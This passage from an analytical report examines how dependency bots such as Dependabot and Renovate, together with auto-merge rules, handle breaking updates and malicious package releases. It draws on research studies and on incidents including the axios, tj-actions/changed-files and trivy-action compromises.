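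Maintainers confirmed one of those three, an update to commons-lang3, a general-purpose Apache library, in Universal Media Server, a media streaming program. The new version changed how the library calculated the Jaro–Winkler distance, a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. The project relied on the old results, so merging the update would have broken part of its logic. The function still existed and returned a number, so the project built normally and its tests passed. The researchers found the problem by reading the code before anyone had merged the update. The paper's text describes the release as minor, but its table of results lists it as major. The difference matters because most merge rules would have held back a major release.

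The checks worked better in a case from *BreakGuard*, a 2026 study of breaking updates. The project dropwizard-pac4j moved from version 2.10.5.1 to 2.14.1 of jackson-databind, a library for converting data to and from JSON. The update was numbered as a minor release, and the functions the project called looked unchanged. But the new version needed a class that a companion package no longer contained, so the program crashed when it tried to set up the library. All 16 tests that had passed before the update now failed. If the project had a rule to merge minor releases, only the checks would have stopped this update.

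One developer, in a GitHub comment quoted by He and colleagues, said that their team had been "frequently bitten by dependency upgrades causing breakages". The team preferred to schedule its own updates and tended to make them only when it was nearly ready to publish a release.

None of these cases is an auto-merged update that caused an outage, and the usual research methods are poorly suited to finding one. One example is BUMP, a collection of breaking updates in Java projects produced by CHAINS, a research project at KTH in Stockholm. According to CHAINS, the researchers searched 4,148 projects for pull requests that updated a dependency and kept the 5,364 with failing checks. They then rebuilt each project before and after the update. In 628 cases, the project passed before the update and failed after it, and 571 remained once the researchers removed unreliable cases.

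Because this procedure discards every update that passes its checks, it can't find a break that the tests missed. To find one, a researcher would have to connect a later fault with the update that caused it. The commit that restores the old version may not mention an outage, and a company may keep its incident report private. If the bot merged the update without a pull request, as Renovate does in its branch mode, there is no page where someone could comment afterwards.

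Once someone identifies the update responsible, undoing it is usually simple. Reverting the commit restores the old version file and lockfile, and the next build installs the old package. Undoing the update is harder if the new version has already changed stored data or if later updates depend on it.

### Test results from other projects

A project with weak tests can check whether the same update passed other projects' tests. Dependabot's pull requests have a badge that shows this as a compatibility score, the share of attempted updates that succeeded. An attempt counts if another project moved the same package between the same two versions, has automated checks, and was passing them before the update. The badge shows "unknown" if there are fewer than five attempts.

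Rombaut and colleagues compared 579,206 Dependabot pull requests, opened between June 2017 and June 2021, with 618,045 of the bot's score records. They found that 83 per cent of the recorded updates had fewer than five attempts. The share was 43 per cent among the records they could match to one of these pull requests. The matched records tended to involve more popular packages.

The shortage is partly due to scores requiring an exact match on both versions. A project moving from 4.2.0 to 4.2.2 doesn't count towards the score for moving from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2. When the researchers pooled attempts from all starting versions with the same major number, 68 per cent of the records had at least five attempts, up from 17 per cent. The pooled score is less precise, though, because it includes updates that differ from the one a user is considering.

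Most scores were high. Of those based on at least five attempts, 76 per cent were above 90 per cent, and the share rose to 89 per cent among those matched to pull requests. The badge displays a perfect score the same way whether it comes from five attempts or five hundred. Rombaut and colleagues calculated a 90 per cent confidence interval for each score, and half of the intervals extended more than 15 percentage points from the published figure. In a hypothetical case from their paper, a developer trusts a score of 100 per cent, merges the update, and later learns that the score came from five attempts, one of them her own.

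Many attempts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the score combines results from test suites with similar gaps. Suppose a release breaks one project in twenty, and the tests in the affected projects catch 47 per cent of those breaks. Only about 2.4 per cent of attempts would fail, and the score would be close to 98 per cent, because the breaks that the tests missed would count as successes.

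Rombaut and colleagues also checked how well the score predicted whether developers would merge an update. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the score alone reached 0.62. A model based on the project's own history, such as how many Dependabot pull requests it had merged before, reached 0.76. The history model may have done better only because teams that usually merge updates keep merging them, so the result doesn't show that history is a better guide to safety.

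Mend also uses adoption data in its merge confidence rating. In principle, this data can reveal a break that no test suite catches, because users who run into trouble may go back to the old version. But it takes time to accumulate, so the first projects to adopt a release don't have it. Mend chooses the threshold for a high rating, so a team that uses that rating in a merge rule is relying on Mend's judgement.

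### False alarms

Tests also fail when nothing is wrong with the update. A test may depend on a service that is down, or it may be flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Under auto-merge, each false alarm holds back a safe update, possibly a security fix, until someone investigates.

The Greenkeeper bot opened an issue when a new dependency release appeared to break a project whose accepted version range already included it. A study by Rombaut and colleagues, as summarised by He and colleagues, found that these issues created a large amount of maintenance work. Many were false alarms caused by problems in the projects' own CI systems.

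Dependabot's users sometimes merge an update despite a failed check. Rombaut and colleagues found that developers had merged 28 per cent of the pull requests with failed checks. The researchers suggest that these developers knew the failures were unrelated to the updates. That may often be true, but the merge records don't show whether a developer had investigated the failure or had stopped taking failures seriously. A rule that requires passing checks would have blocked all of these merges, including any that were mistakes.

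Of the 15 updates that Hejderup and Gousios judged safe, one had failing tests. One case is far too few for a reliable rate, but it can illustrate how false alarms might affect the worked example. If one in fifteen of the 294 harmless updates failed its tests, there would be about 20 false alarms alongside the three real breaks that the tests caught. About one in eight failed pull requests would then contain a real break. A developer could easily start to assume that failures are noise and merge one of the real breaks by hand.

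BUMP reproduced only 628 of 5,364 failures, but that doesn't show how common false alarms are. BUMP also excluded a candidate if the old version of the project no longer built, which is fairly common with old software and can happen whether or not the original failure was real.

### Tools that go beyond the existing tests

Analysing code without running it can cover gaps in a test suite. Hejderup and Gousios built Uppdatera, a tool that compares the old and new source of a package and lists the functions that changed. It then maps which functions can call which others, and warns if the project's code can reach a changed function. It caught an average of 74 per cent of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64 per cent of those in indirect ones. It missed some because certain libraries select which code to call only while the program is running.

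Uppdatera warned about all four unsafe updates in the set of 22 real updates, including the three that had passed the tests. It also warned about seven of the 15 safe updates, because it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless reorganisation of the code. A merge rule that required its approval would have sent nearly half of the safe updates to a person. The tool may be more useful for showing a reviewer which parts of the project to check.

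Another approach is to write the missing tests. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) describes a program that finds every method in a project that calls a particular library and asks a language model to write tests for each method. The program keeps the tests that pass against the old version of the library, then runs them against the new version, where a failure suggests that the update has broken something. The model doesn't see what changed between the versions, so a project can reuse the tests for later updates.

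The researchers tried this on 89 breaking updates from BUMP, using three models and three amounts of surrounding code. The best combination, GPT-4o with the full source of the class that contained each method, detected 27 of the 89 breaks (30.3 per cent). The mean cost was about 90 US cents per update, but the median was 9 cents, because a few projects that called the library in hundreds of places accounted for much of the cost.

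Most of the generated tests were unusable. Even the most productive combination, Qwen3-Coder with the full class, produced a working test for only 22.4 per cent of the 5,790 methods. The unusable tests usually failed to compile, often because they referred to something that didn't exist. Each model had one attempt and never saw the compiler's error messages, so Raj and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Newer models that can run and correct their tests may do considerably better, but this experiment didn't measure that.

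Across all the combinations, 95.1 per cent of the test cases that detected a break crashed because a class or method was missing. Only 25 of 3,566 compared a value with an expected result, the kind of test that could have caught the change in commons-lang3. The models had no description of what the library was supposed to return, so their tests mostly checked that a call finished without an error.

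Each project's own tests had already caught the breaks used in the experiment, which is how those breaks got into BUMP. The 30.3 per cent therefore means that the generated tests found fewer than a third of the breaks that existing tests had found. It doesn't show how many breaks they would find that existing tests had missed, which a team using auto-merge would need to know.

Raj and colleagues also looked at why tests had missed a break. In the updates where no generated test detected the problem, 78.4 per cent of the tests never loaded the class that had changed. The researchers read a sample of 80 of the remaining tests. In 32 of them, the test either called a different method or caught the error and carried on, which hid the failure. In 11, the inputs didn't trigger the change. One test used a JSON library to read a value as text and supplied text, but the break occurred only when the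 value was a number.

The other 37 called the affected method correctly and still passed. Some involved SLF4J, a library that Java programs use to write log messages. Between versions 1.7.36 and 2.0.2, it changed how it finds the component that stores the messages. If a project has only the older type of component, the new version uses a substitute that discards every message. A test that writes a log message still finishes without an error. The program also runs without an error in production, so the team may not discover that its logs are empty until it needs them to investigate another problem.

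## Malicious releases that bots merged

An attacker who adds harmful code to a popular package has good reason to keep the rest of it working, because a failed test would draw attention to the update. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. In one of them, 1.14.1, the library's own code was the same as in 1.14.0, so tests of a project's web requests would have given the same results. Within an hour, a bot had merged the new version into at least one project's main branch.

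### How the attacker took over axios

The attack began about two weeks earlier. In a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list, axios's lead maintainer wrote that someone posing as the founder of a real company made contact and sent an invitation to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and apparent profiles of its staff. During a later video meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date and installed the missing item, assuming it was related to Microsoft Teams. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The attacker used it to obtain the credentials for the maintainer's npm account.

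On 30 March, a package called plain-crypto-js, whose name resembled that of the genuine package crypto-js, appeared on npm. At 00:21 UTC the next day, the attacker published axios 1.14.1 with plain-crypto-js added as a dependency. At about 01:00, the attacker published version 0.30.4, from an older line of axios releases, with the same change.

No axios code used the new dependency, but npm let a package run a script when it was installed. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) explains that the script in plain-crypto-js downloaded and started a trojan for macOS, Windows or Linux. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's description with a clean copy, so a developer who looked in the folder afterwards would have found no trace of the script.

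The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete the first reports of the problem. Another maintainer noticed but couldn't lock out the hijacked account, which had more permissions, and so warned users and contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean group and says that Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

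A move from 1.14.0 to 1.14.1 is a patch update, the type that merge rules most often allow. Renovate's sample rule would have accepted 1.14.1 but held back 0.30.4, because it excludes versions below 1.0.0. The npm registry data did show signs of a problem. The project's automated release process had published 1.14.0, but 1.14.1 came straight from the maintainer's account, which had a new email address. A merge rule could check for such changes, but neither Renovate's sample rule nor GitHub's sample workflow does.

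The release could spread faster through ordinary installs than through bots. The security company Huntress saw its first infection 89 seconds after publication and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers, according to VentureBeat. Any project that accepted a range of versions and had no lockfile could install axios 1.14.1 by running its usual installation command. Wright notes in *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* that projects whose lockfiles held axios to an earlier version were safe. But dependency bots update lockfiles, so in a project with a bot this protection might last only until the bot's next run.

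### What GitGuardian counted

The best figures on the role bots played come from GitGuardian, a company that sells security products, including tools for tracking leaked credentials. It searched public repositories for changes that moved a project to a malicious version of axios. The earliest it found came from Dependabot, five minutes after the malicious version was published. Dependabot normally commits to its own branch, so this was probably a proposal, not yet a merge. Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing a new version only in July 2026, so in March it waited only if a project had set a delay itself.

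| What GitGuardian counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version | at least 895 |
| Of those, still available for analysis | 527 |
| Changes pushed directly to a branch | 313 |
| Changes made through a pull request | 214 |
| Pull requests that a bot opened | 154 |
| Bot-opened pull requests merged into the main branch | 95 |
| Of those, merged by a bot account | 50 |

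Dependabot opened 111 of the 154 pull requests and Renovate opened 30. GitGuardian doesn't name the bots behind the other 13.

Bots therefore both opened and merged the pull request in at least 50 repositories, about a third of the bot-opened pull requests and a little under a tenth of the 527 repositories. Both shares are uncertain because 368 of the original 895 repositories had dropped out by the time of the analysis. Their owners may have deleted the change or made the repository private. If projects that noticed the problem quickly were more likely to do this, the remaining 527 would overrepresent less attentive projects.

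The 313 direct changes might also include some automatic ones, but GitGuardian doesn't break down this group. In Renovate's branch mode, an update reaches the main branch without a pull request, so it would be hard to tell apart from a developer's own update in GitGuardian's figures.

Some accounts overstate the bots' role. *Renovate & Dependabot*, a summary on the news site daily.dev, says all 95 pull requests were "merged automatically", then adds that only some went through without human interaction. GitGuardian's own conclusion describes updates reaching main branches "without a single human approval", although GitGuardian attributes only 50 of the 95 merges to bots.

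The other 45 merges came from accounts that weren't bots, so people presumably made them. The division is approximate, because a workflow can merge under a person's name if it uses that person's access token, and some teams have a bot that merges only after a colleague has approved. GitGuardian describes the 50 as having had no user interaction, but doesn't explain how it ruled out an earlier approval.

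Even so, the 45 merges by people cast doubt on the idea that a person's approval would have kept the malicious axios release out. Bots left 104 of their pull requests unmerged, and people later merged 43 per cent of those. These people could have noticed plain-crypto-js, a package their projects had never used. A lockfile updated for the new release would have listed it, and comparing the two axios releases would have shown that this dependency was the only meaningful change. Most of these people probably saw a patch update from a familiar bot with passing checks and merged it as usual. Developers in He and colleagues' survey described working in much this way.

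GitGuardian doesn't report why the remaining 59 pull requests stayed open, so they aren't evidence of good reviewing. Some reviewers may have been suspicious, but the malicious versions were online during the night in Europe, and many maintainers there may have been asleep until after npm had removed those versions. Some projects' checks may also have failed for unrelated reasons. Measuring how well people did would require knowing how many looked at the update and decided against it.

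GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the risk it describes, and it examined only public repositories. Companies keep most of their code in private ones, where merge rules could be stricter or looser. Its count also doesn't measure what share of all axios infections came through bots, because it excludes computers that installed the package without recording a change in a public repository.

On the day of the attack, a few hours after npm removed the packages, Straßberger (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, warned the same mailing list that projects with automatic patch updates might have run the malicious script on their build machines. He gave Authelia, a login server, as a quick example and guessed that there were more.

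### The merge at JHipster

GitGuardian's main example is generator-jhipster, the central repository of JHipster, an open-source tool that generates the starting code for web applications. Its workflow for merging Dependabot's pull requests followed the pattern of GitHub's sample. The sample allows only patch releases of one named package, but JHipster's rule allowed every update that wasn't a major release, for any package. Narrowing the rule to patch releases wouldn't have protected a project already on axios 1.14.0.

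Dependabot proposed the malicious version 40 minutes after its publication, and the workflow merged it 16 minutes later. To stop the merge, a maintainer would have had to know that something was wrong and act within those 16 minutes. GitGuardian reports that GitHub code searches find thousands of workflows that allow this kind of merging, but doesn't say how many were in use.

The update reached JHipster's main branch, though GitGuardian says it reached production code. Users receive a new version of JHipster when its maintainers publish one, and the maintainers' later messages mention no release that contained the malicious axios.

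On 3 April, Dubois (2026), who leads the response in the thread, forwarded a security notice from GitHub to the project's public mailing list. GitHub had found 13 workflow runs in five of the project's repositories that installed the malicious package and exchanged data with the attacker's server. Nine of the runs were in generator-jhipster.

The period GitHub gives for generator-jhipster starts at 00:27:54, less than seven minutes after publication and about half an hour before Dependabot proposed the update, so a project with no auto-merge rule could have had the same first exposure. GitHub doesn't explain in the notice what triggered each run. JHipster's tests may have generated a sample application and installed the newest packages its version ranges allowed, which would have brought in axios without any change to the repository. The merge may have led to some of the later runs, which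 continued until two minutes before npm removed the package, but GitHub doesn't identify which ones, if any.

It is also unclear what the attacker obtained. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux trojan first sent a list of the files in several folders, then crashed on machines that run automated jobs because it tried to look up the name of a logged-in user and there wasn't one. GitHub's network records would show an exchange of data even if only the file list got out. But GitHub couldn't rule out a more serious leak, and it advised the maintainers to replace every password and access token available to the affected runs.

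Dubois replaced the credential for Docker Hub, from which users download ready-to-run copies of JHipster, and found no suspicious activity in its logs. Nobody was sure whose npm token two smaller repositories had been using, so Dubois removed most people's permission to publish on npm until the maintainers could find out. The messages end without any sign of misuse, so the only demonstrated harm to JHipster was the loss of a few days of volunteers' time.

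### Why approval can come too late

A malicious dependency usually first exposes a project to harm before the merge, because the checks have to install the package. Any installation script runs at that point, before the first test and before a person or a rule decides whether to merge. ReversingLabs, a security company that examined an earlier attack, describes the same order of events and hopes the checks will detect the malicious code once it runs, but ordinary tests aren't designed to do that.

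A reviewer who waits for the checks before looking at an update has therefore already let its code run. Reviewing it then can keep the package out of the main branch, but it can't undo a theft from the build machine. To prevent theft, the team would have to inspect the update before starting the checks, or run them somewhere with nothing to steal.

The harm malicious code can do during testing depends on the machine and on what the workflow gives it. GitHub's own build machines are new virtual machines for each run, so the malware disappears when the run ends. On a company's own machines, it may remain for the next job. According to GitGuardian, a workflow responding to an ordinary pull request in this situation can only read the repository and can't access the project's stored secrets. Read access can still be harmful for a private project, since the attacker can copy the code. Another type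 of trigger gives the workflow all of the secrets, and attackers have exploited it in attacks on the build workflows themselves.

Even if a malicious release has already run in testing, the decision to merge it matters because merging usually increases the harm. Builds of the main branch often have the credentials needed to publish packages or update a live service. Developers also fetch the new lockfile and install the package on their own computers, where they keep their own keys. The malicious code may therefore be able to steal credentials that were not available in testing.

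OpenAI had an exposure of this more serious kind, although its account doesn't mention a dependency bot. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that a workflow for signing OpenAI's macOS applications downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies software as coming from OpenAI, which an attacker could have used to make a fake ChatGPT application look genuine. OpenAI thought theft was unlikely, given the order in which the job's steps ran, but replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their applications by 8 May. It found no changes to the software it had published. It blamed a workflow setting that referred to a movable label instead of an exact commit, and the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

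A malicious update can harm a product's users only if the team releases a version that contains or installs the malicious code. In the axios attack, the trojan ran on machines that installed the package, so visitors to a website built with axios wouldn't have run it. Programmers could have run it by installing another npm package that depended on axios. Vanderlee and Carrera cite reports that the malicious update had spread to several such packages, but they don't say whether bots were involved.

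In an earlier attack, programmers could be infected by running tests, without merging anything. In October 2021, a hijacked version of ua-parser-js, a package that identifies a visitor's browser and device, reached programmers who used the Kotlin language to produce JavaScript, because Kotlin's tools installed it indirectly. Sonatype's *Popular npm Project Used by Millions Hijacked in Supply-Chain Attack* quotes a vice-president of JetBrains, the company behind Kotlin, as saying that anyone who had run a certain kind of test for the first time during a four-hour period on the afternoon of the attack was most likely affected.

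npm has since closed the easiest route. From version 12, released in July 2026, it doesn't run installation scripts unless a project has allowed them. An attacker can still put harmful code in the package itself, where it will run as soon as a test loads the package, so the order of events remains a problem even with the new default.

### The bots' part in other attacks

Package maintainers had a warning about auto-merge long before axios. On 12 July 2018, an attacker published malicious versions of two packages from ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, through the account of a maintainer who had reused a password. The installation script sent the attacker a file that often contained the user's npm publishing credentials, which the attacker could have used to hijack more packages. One of the two versions was available for about two hours. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published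 on July 12th, 2018* (2018) recommends that package maintainers "be careful with using any services that auto-merge dependency upgrades". ESLint didn't report that a bot had merged either version, so the advice was about a risk the attack had revealed.

The evidence about bots in the attacks since then is uneven.

| Packages | Date | When the harmful code took effect | What is documented about bots |
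|---|---|---|---|
| ua-parser-js | October 2021 | On installation | No known bot merge |
| colors | January 2022 | When a program loaded the package | No known bot merge |
| faker | January 2022 | The new release was empty | No known bot merge |
| eslint-config-prettier | July 2025 | On installation, on Windows | A bot merged it at one named company |
| chalk and debug | September 2025 | In users' web browsers | The risk, but no count of merges |
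| keyv and others (Shai-Hulud) | August 2026 | On installation | Spread through build machines, with no bot merge reported |

The clearest case apart from axios is eslint-config-prettier, a package of settings that stops two code-formatting tools from conflicting. Its maintainer entered credentials on a phishing site that imitated npm. According to ReversingLabs, the first malicious version appeared at 15:51 GMT on 18 July 2025 and the last was removed at 18:40. At Dott, a company that runs public bike fleets, Dependabot opened a pull request for the malicious update and another bot approved and merged it.

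This package was a development tool, and its malicious versions, which included 9.1.1 and 10.1.7, were numbered as patch releases. Teams tend to consider both development tools and patch releases safe. At Dott, the same automation later replaced the bad version with a clean one released three days afterwards. This protected later installations but couldn't reverse anything the malware had already done.

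ReversingLabs found 46 public lockfiles that contained version 10.1.7, including one in a Microsoft project. It called automated upgrades the main reason that the attack probably had a significant effect on other organisations. Its evidence is too limited to support that claim, because it names one repository where a bot merged the update and says only that it found "several" with automated upgrades of this kind. Kurmi (2025), in *Supply Chain Security Alert*, reports that multiple repositories merged pull requests from Dependabot and Renovate, but not whether people or bots merged them. ReversingLabs and Kurmi's company both sell products that detect such attacks. The malware ran only on Windows, so a check on a Linux build machine would have installed the package without running the malware.

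There is no documented case of a bot merging the malicious releases of ua-parser-js, but almost any merge rule would have allowed at least one of them. CERT-EU's *NPM library UA-Parser-JS hijacked* (2021) says the attacker used the developer's account to publish versions that installed software that stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. The three versions were numbered 0.7.29, 0.8.0 and 1.0.0, and CNCF TAG Security's *Compromise of NPM package ua-parser-js* suggests that the attacker chose these numbers to reach as many people as possible, whatever versions their projects accepted. The versions were available for about four hours, and Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) concluded that the damage to development teams would be limited to those that had downloaded the package or built their software in that time.

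Marak Squires, the maintainer of colors and faker, sabotaged both packages himself after trying without success to earn money from his work. On 5 January 2022, he replaced faker, which generates made-up data for tests, with an empty release numbered 6.6.6. Three days later, he added an endless loop to colors, which programs use to print coloured text. Ben Josef (2022), in *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker*, found that users had downloaded the sabotaged version, colors 1.4.1, a total of 95,397 times by the following day. Protecting a publisher's account does not prevent this kind of sabotage, because the account's rightful owner is publishing the release.

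Auto-merge rules would probably have worked fairly well against both releases. Faker 6.6.6 was numbered as a major release, which most rules leave to a person, and tests that used the package would have failed because it was empty. Colors 1.4.1 looked like a patch, but its loop started as soon as a program loaded it, so any check that loaded it would have hung. Projects whose tests never loaded colors had less protection.

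The damage from colors spread by another route, which the programmer Russ Cox described in *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), a post on his blog, research!rsc. When someone installed a command-line tool that used colors, npm picked the newest version of colors that the tool allowed, even if the tool's developers had never tried it. Cox wanted npm to use the versions the developers had tested, so that a new release would reach a tool's users only after its developers had adopted it. A bot that proposes an update and runs the tests first is closer to Cox's proposal than npm's behaviour was, but it helps less when the attacker makes sure the tests still pass.

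In September 2025, an attacker hijacked chalk and debug, two small packages for printing text and diagnostic messages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes malicious releases that replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser application that loaded them, so that payments could go to the attacker. The code targeted users of finished products and would have found nothing to steal during a test on a build machine, so the decisions to merge and release the update mattered more than they did with axios. The releases were available for about two hours. GitHub points out that an update tool could easily open a pull request in that time, but that doesn't establish how many bots did so or whether any merged the update.

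Shai-Hulud is a series of worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next. The first two waves spread through npm packages in September and November 2025 and collected credentials. Brad LaPorte, marketing chief at the security company Morphisec, described a later wave in a column for SC Media. On 4 August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library for storing temporary data, and published malicious versions. Within hours, the worm had spread to more than 1,280 packages.

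The worm spread through automation, though LaPorte's account doesn't mention dependency bots. When a build machine installed an infected package, the worm's script searched the machine for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it used the token to release infected versions of the victim's packages, which other build machines installed. This cycle could start when a bot's pull request triggered a build, or when a developer made an unrelated change to a project that accepted new versions automatically. Nobody seems to have measured how often each happened.

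A merge rule that required proof of a package's origin would have held back axios 1.14.1, which the attacker published outside the project's usual process, but not the malicious keyv release. In that case the attacker put the code in the real repository and let the project's own workflow build and publish it, so the release had valid proof of origin. The worm's script ran on installation, even though npm had turned such scripts off by default a month earlier. This suggests that many build machines were still using older versions of npm or had allowed the scripts to run.

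## Attacks on build workflows that trusted the bots

Build workflows also have dependencies. On GitHub, a workflow can call an action, which is a ready-made step that somebody else maintains, such as one that scans a product for known vulnerabilities. Most workflows refer to an action by a version label, usually a Git tag that can be moved to a different commit. More careful teams pin the action to an exact commit. Dependabot and Renovate can update both kinds of reference.

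Attackers target actions because actions run on build machines, where workflows often hold secrets such as passwords and access tokens. In the attacks described here, attackers either put a bot's name on their own changes or moved a version label, which led a real bot to propose their code.

### Commits falsely labelled as Dependabot's

Between 8 and 11 July 2023, an attacker began adding malicious commits to hundreds of public and private repositories. *Surprise*, a report by Checkmarx, the security company that found the commits, says most of the victims had Indonesian accounts. The commits had the message "fix" and appeared to come from `dependabot[bot]`. They added a workflow that sent the project's secrets to the attacker whenever someone pushed a change. They also added a line to every JavaScript file to capture passwords that visitors typed into web forms.

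The attacker, not Dependabot, made these commits. Git accepts whatever author name the person making a commit supplies. Checkmarx contacted victims, examined their account activity and found that the attacker had used stolen personal access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub as their owner. It couldn't establish how the attacker got the tokens. GitHub confirmed that it had seen attackers use Dependabot's name this way to win users' trust.

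CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits* says that maintainers merged the commits, but also that the attacker stole tokens to push the commits directly. Checkmarx investigated the attack first-hand and describes only direct pushes. If that is right, no merge rule or reviewer let the code in, and the false name served to keep people from looking at it afterwards. Checkmarx thinks the attacker was counting on developers not to read Dependabot's changes. This is an inference about motive, but Checkmarx itself did not notice the commits until 24 July, 16 days after they began.

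### The tj-actions/changed-files compromise

In March 2025, an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a pull request has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, traces the attack back to November 2024. A maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool for finding bugs in Java code, had put a personal access token in a workflow, and the attacker stole the token about a week later. In March, the attacker used that token to get a second maintainer's token, then used the second one to alter an action belonging to another project, reviewdog. One of tj-actions' workflows ran the altered action, which gave the attacker a token that could write to the changed-files repository.

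The first target was Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, a workflow in one of its open-source projects ran a malicious version of changed-files and leaked a token. Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage. At 16:57, the attacker moved the action's 361 version labels to a malicious commit. Workflows that called the action by one of those labels then ran code that copied secrets from the build machine's memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

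The commit named Renovate as its author and had the title of a lockfile refresh, the type of update that Renovate's maintainers consider safest to merge automatically. Esler (2025) reported the title to a security mailing list in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*.

Investigators disagree about what happened next. According to Unit 42, the attacker added the commit to a genuine pull request from Renovate, which then merged automatically under the project's settings. If so, the settings allowed the merge because Renovate had opened the pull request, even though the attacker had since added to it. Cambridge's setup is meant to prevent this by having GitLab cancel an approval when anyone pushes further changes. Researchers have also shown that some merge rules can misidentify who made a change.

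Renovate's author gave a different account in *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Writing partly from memory because GitHub had taken the repository down, he said he believed that the commit was on no branch. He thought the attacker had copied the details of the latest genuine Renovate commit to make the malicious one less conspicuous, and had not tried to get a pull request accepted. Sharma, whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, also says in *Harden-Runner detection* (2025) that the attacker made the commit outside the repository. Snyk's *Reconstructing the TJ Actions Changed Files GitHub Actions Compromise* (2025) agrees that the commit was on no branch, but relies partly on the forum comment. Unit 42's summary of the whole attack on 2 April mentioned the moved labels but not the merge. It is therefore doubtful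 that the commit was merged automatically.

Even if the merge happened, it added little to the harm. The attacker already had a token that could write to the repository, and the malicious code reached users through the moved labels. Snyk concludes that the attack would have been impossible without write access. At most, the merge would have made the malicious commit look like routine maintenance in the project's history.

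### How many projects leaked secrets

Far fewer repositories were harmed than the 23,000 that used the action. The best figure comes from the security company Endor Labs, as reported in Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, of which 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Some of the other runs were safe because they used a pinned commit or happened before the attacker moved the labels.

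GitGuardian separately counted 1,104 workflow runs in public build logs from the period, of which 276 showed signs that the malicious code had run. In 15 of those, there was nothing to steal. The rest exposed 603 secrets. Of these, 466 were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job, which expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. The other 137 secrets included long-lived credentials for cloud services and for publishing software.

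Both figures may be too low, because project owners had deleted the logs of 256 runs before GitGuardian looked. Security companies had advised them to do so, and owners who found secrets in their logs had the most reason to delete them. When GitGuardian tested the exposed secrets, it could confirm that only 1 per cent still worked. That suggests most owners replaced their credentials, but it doesn't show how many of the secrets worked when they first appeared in the logs.

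### Real bots and the moved labels

Auto-merge did more harm in projects that used changed-files than in the changed-files repository itself. After the attacker moved the version tags to a new commit, the real Renovate proposed that commit as an ordinary update. Renovate's author said that some projects merged these proposals automatically, though he didn't say how many and noted that auto-merge is off by default.

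A commenter in the same discussion named one project that appeared to have done so, maven-lockfile, a tool for locking the exact versions of Java dependencies. The project had pinned its actions to exact commits, so the moved labels couldn't affect it directly, but the bot's update exposed it. Another commenter said that a project that lets a bot change its pins "might as well use tags".

The same thing happened a year later with trivy-action, which runs Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner, Trivy, inside a workflow. An attacker had stolen a token from the Trivy project at the end of February 2026, and GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* says Aqua failed to deal fully with the leaked credentials. On 19 March, an attacker moved 75 of the action's 76 version labels to malicious commits, according to a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. The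 new code collected credentials from the build machine and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. Because scans still worked, workflows that used the labels showed no sign of a problem, as Aqua Security acknowledged.

The remaining label, 0.35.0, stayed safe. Aqua had turned on GitHub's immutable releases before publishing that version, which prevented anyone from moving its label.

Two projects show how the attack reached workflows that used pins. ashishkurmi, in *Compromised aquasecurity/trivy-action detected in GitHub Actions workflows*, a notice from StepSecurity, describes what happened at Capsule, an open-source project:

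1. Capsule had pinned trivy-action to an exact commit.
2. The attacker moved the label 0.33.1 to a malicious commit.
3. Renovate found that the commit had changed and opened a pull request to update the pin.
4. The pull request's checks used the edited workflow, so they ran the malicious action.

The notice told Capsule's maintainers to close the pull request without merging it, but the code had already run. It also gave the standard advice to pin actions to exact commits, which Capsule had already done. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) reports the same sequence at k8gb, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. StepSecurity's monitoring tool detected the problem there because the workflow connected to an address it had never contacted.

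In these cases, the update changed the checks. Renovate may be an exception to GitGuardian's assurance that an ordinary pull request can't reach a project's secrets. A commenter in the 2025 discussion explained that Renovate counts as a trusted contributor because it opens pull requests in repositories where the owner has installed it.

GitGuardian found only "a few" cases in which Renovate moved a pin to malicious code under the same version label, and it doesn't give an exact count. According to a daily.dev summary of StepSecurity's findings, 45 of 767 public repositories examined had run the malicious code, and five of those had exposed secrets their owners had added. These figures cover every way the code could have arrived, including through workflows that used a version label instead of a pin.

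Accounts also differ on how long the danger lasted. Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March. But Sharma, writing on 20 March, found trivy-action still compromised, and Snyk puts the exposure at about 12 hours.

### What a pin protects against

A pin keeps a workflow running the same code until the pin changes, but it isn't evidence that a new commit is safe. If a bot updates the pin whenever the label moves and nobody reviews the new commit, an attacker who moves the label can still get code into the project.

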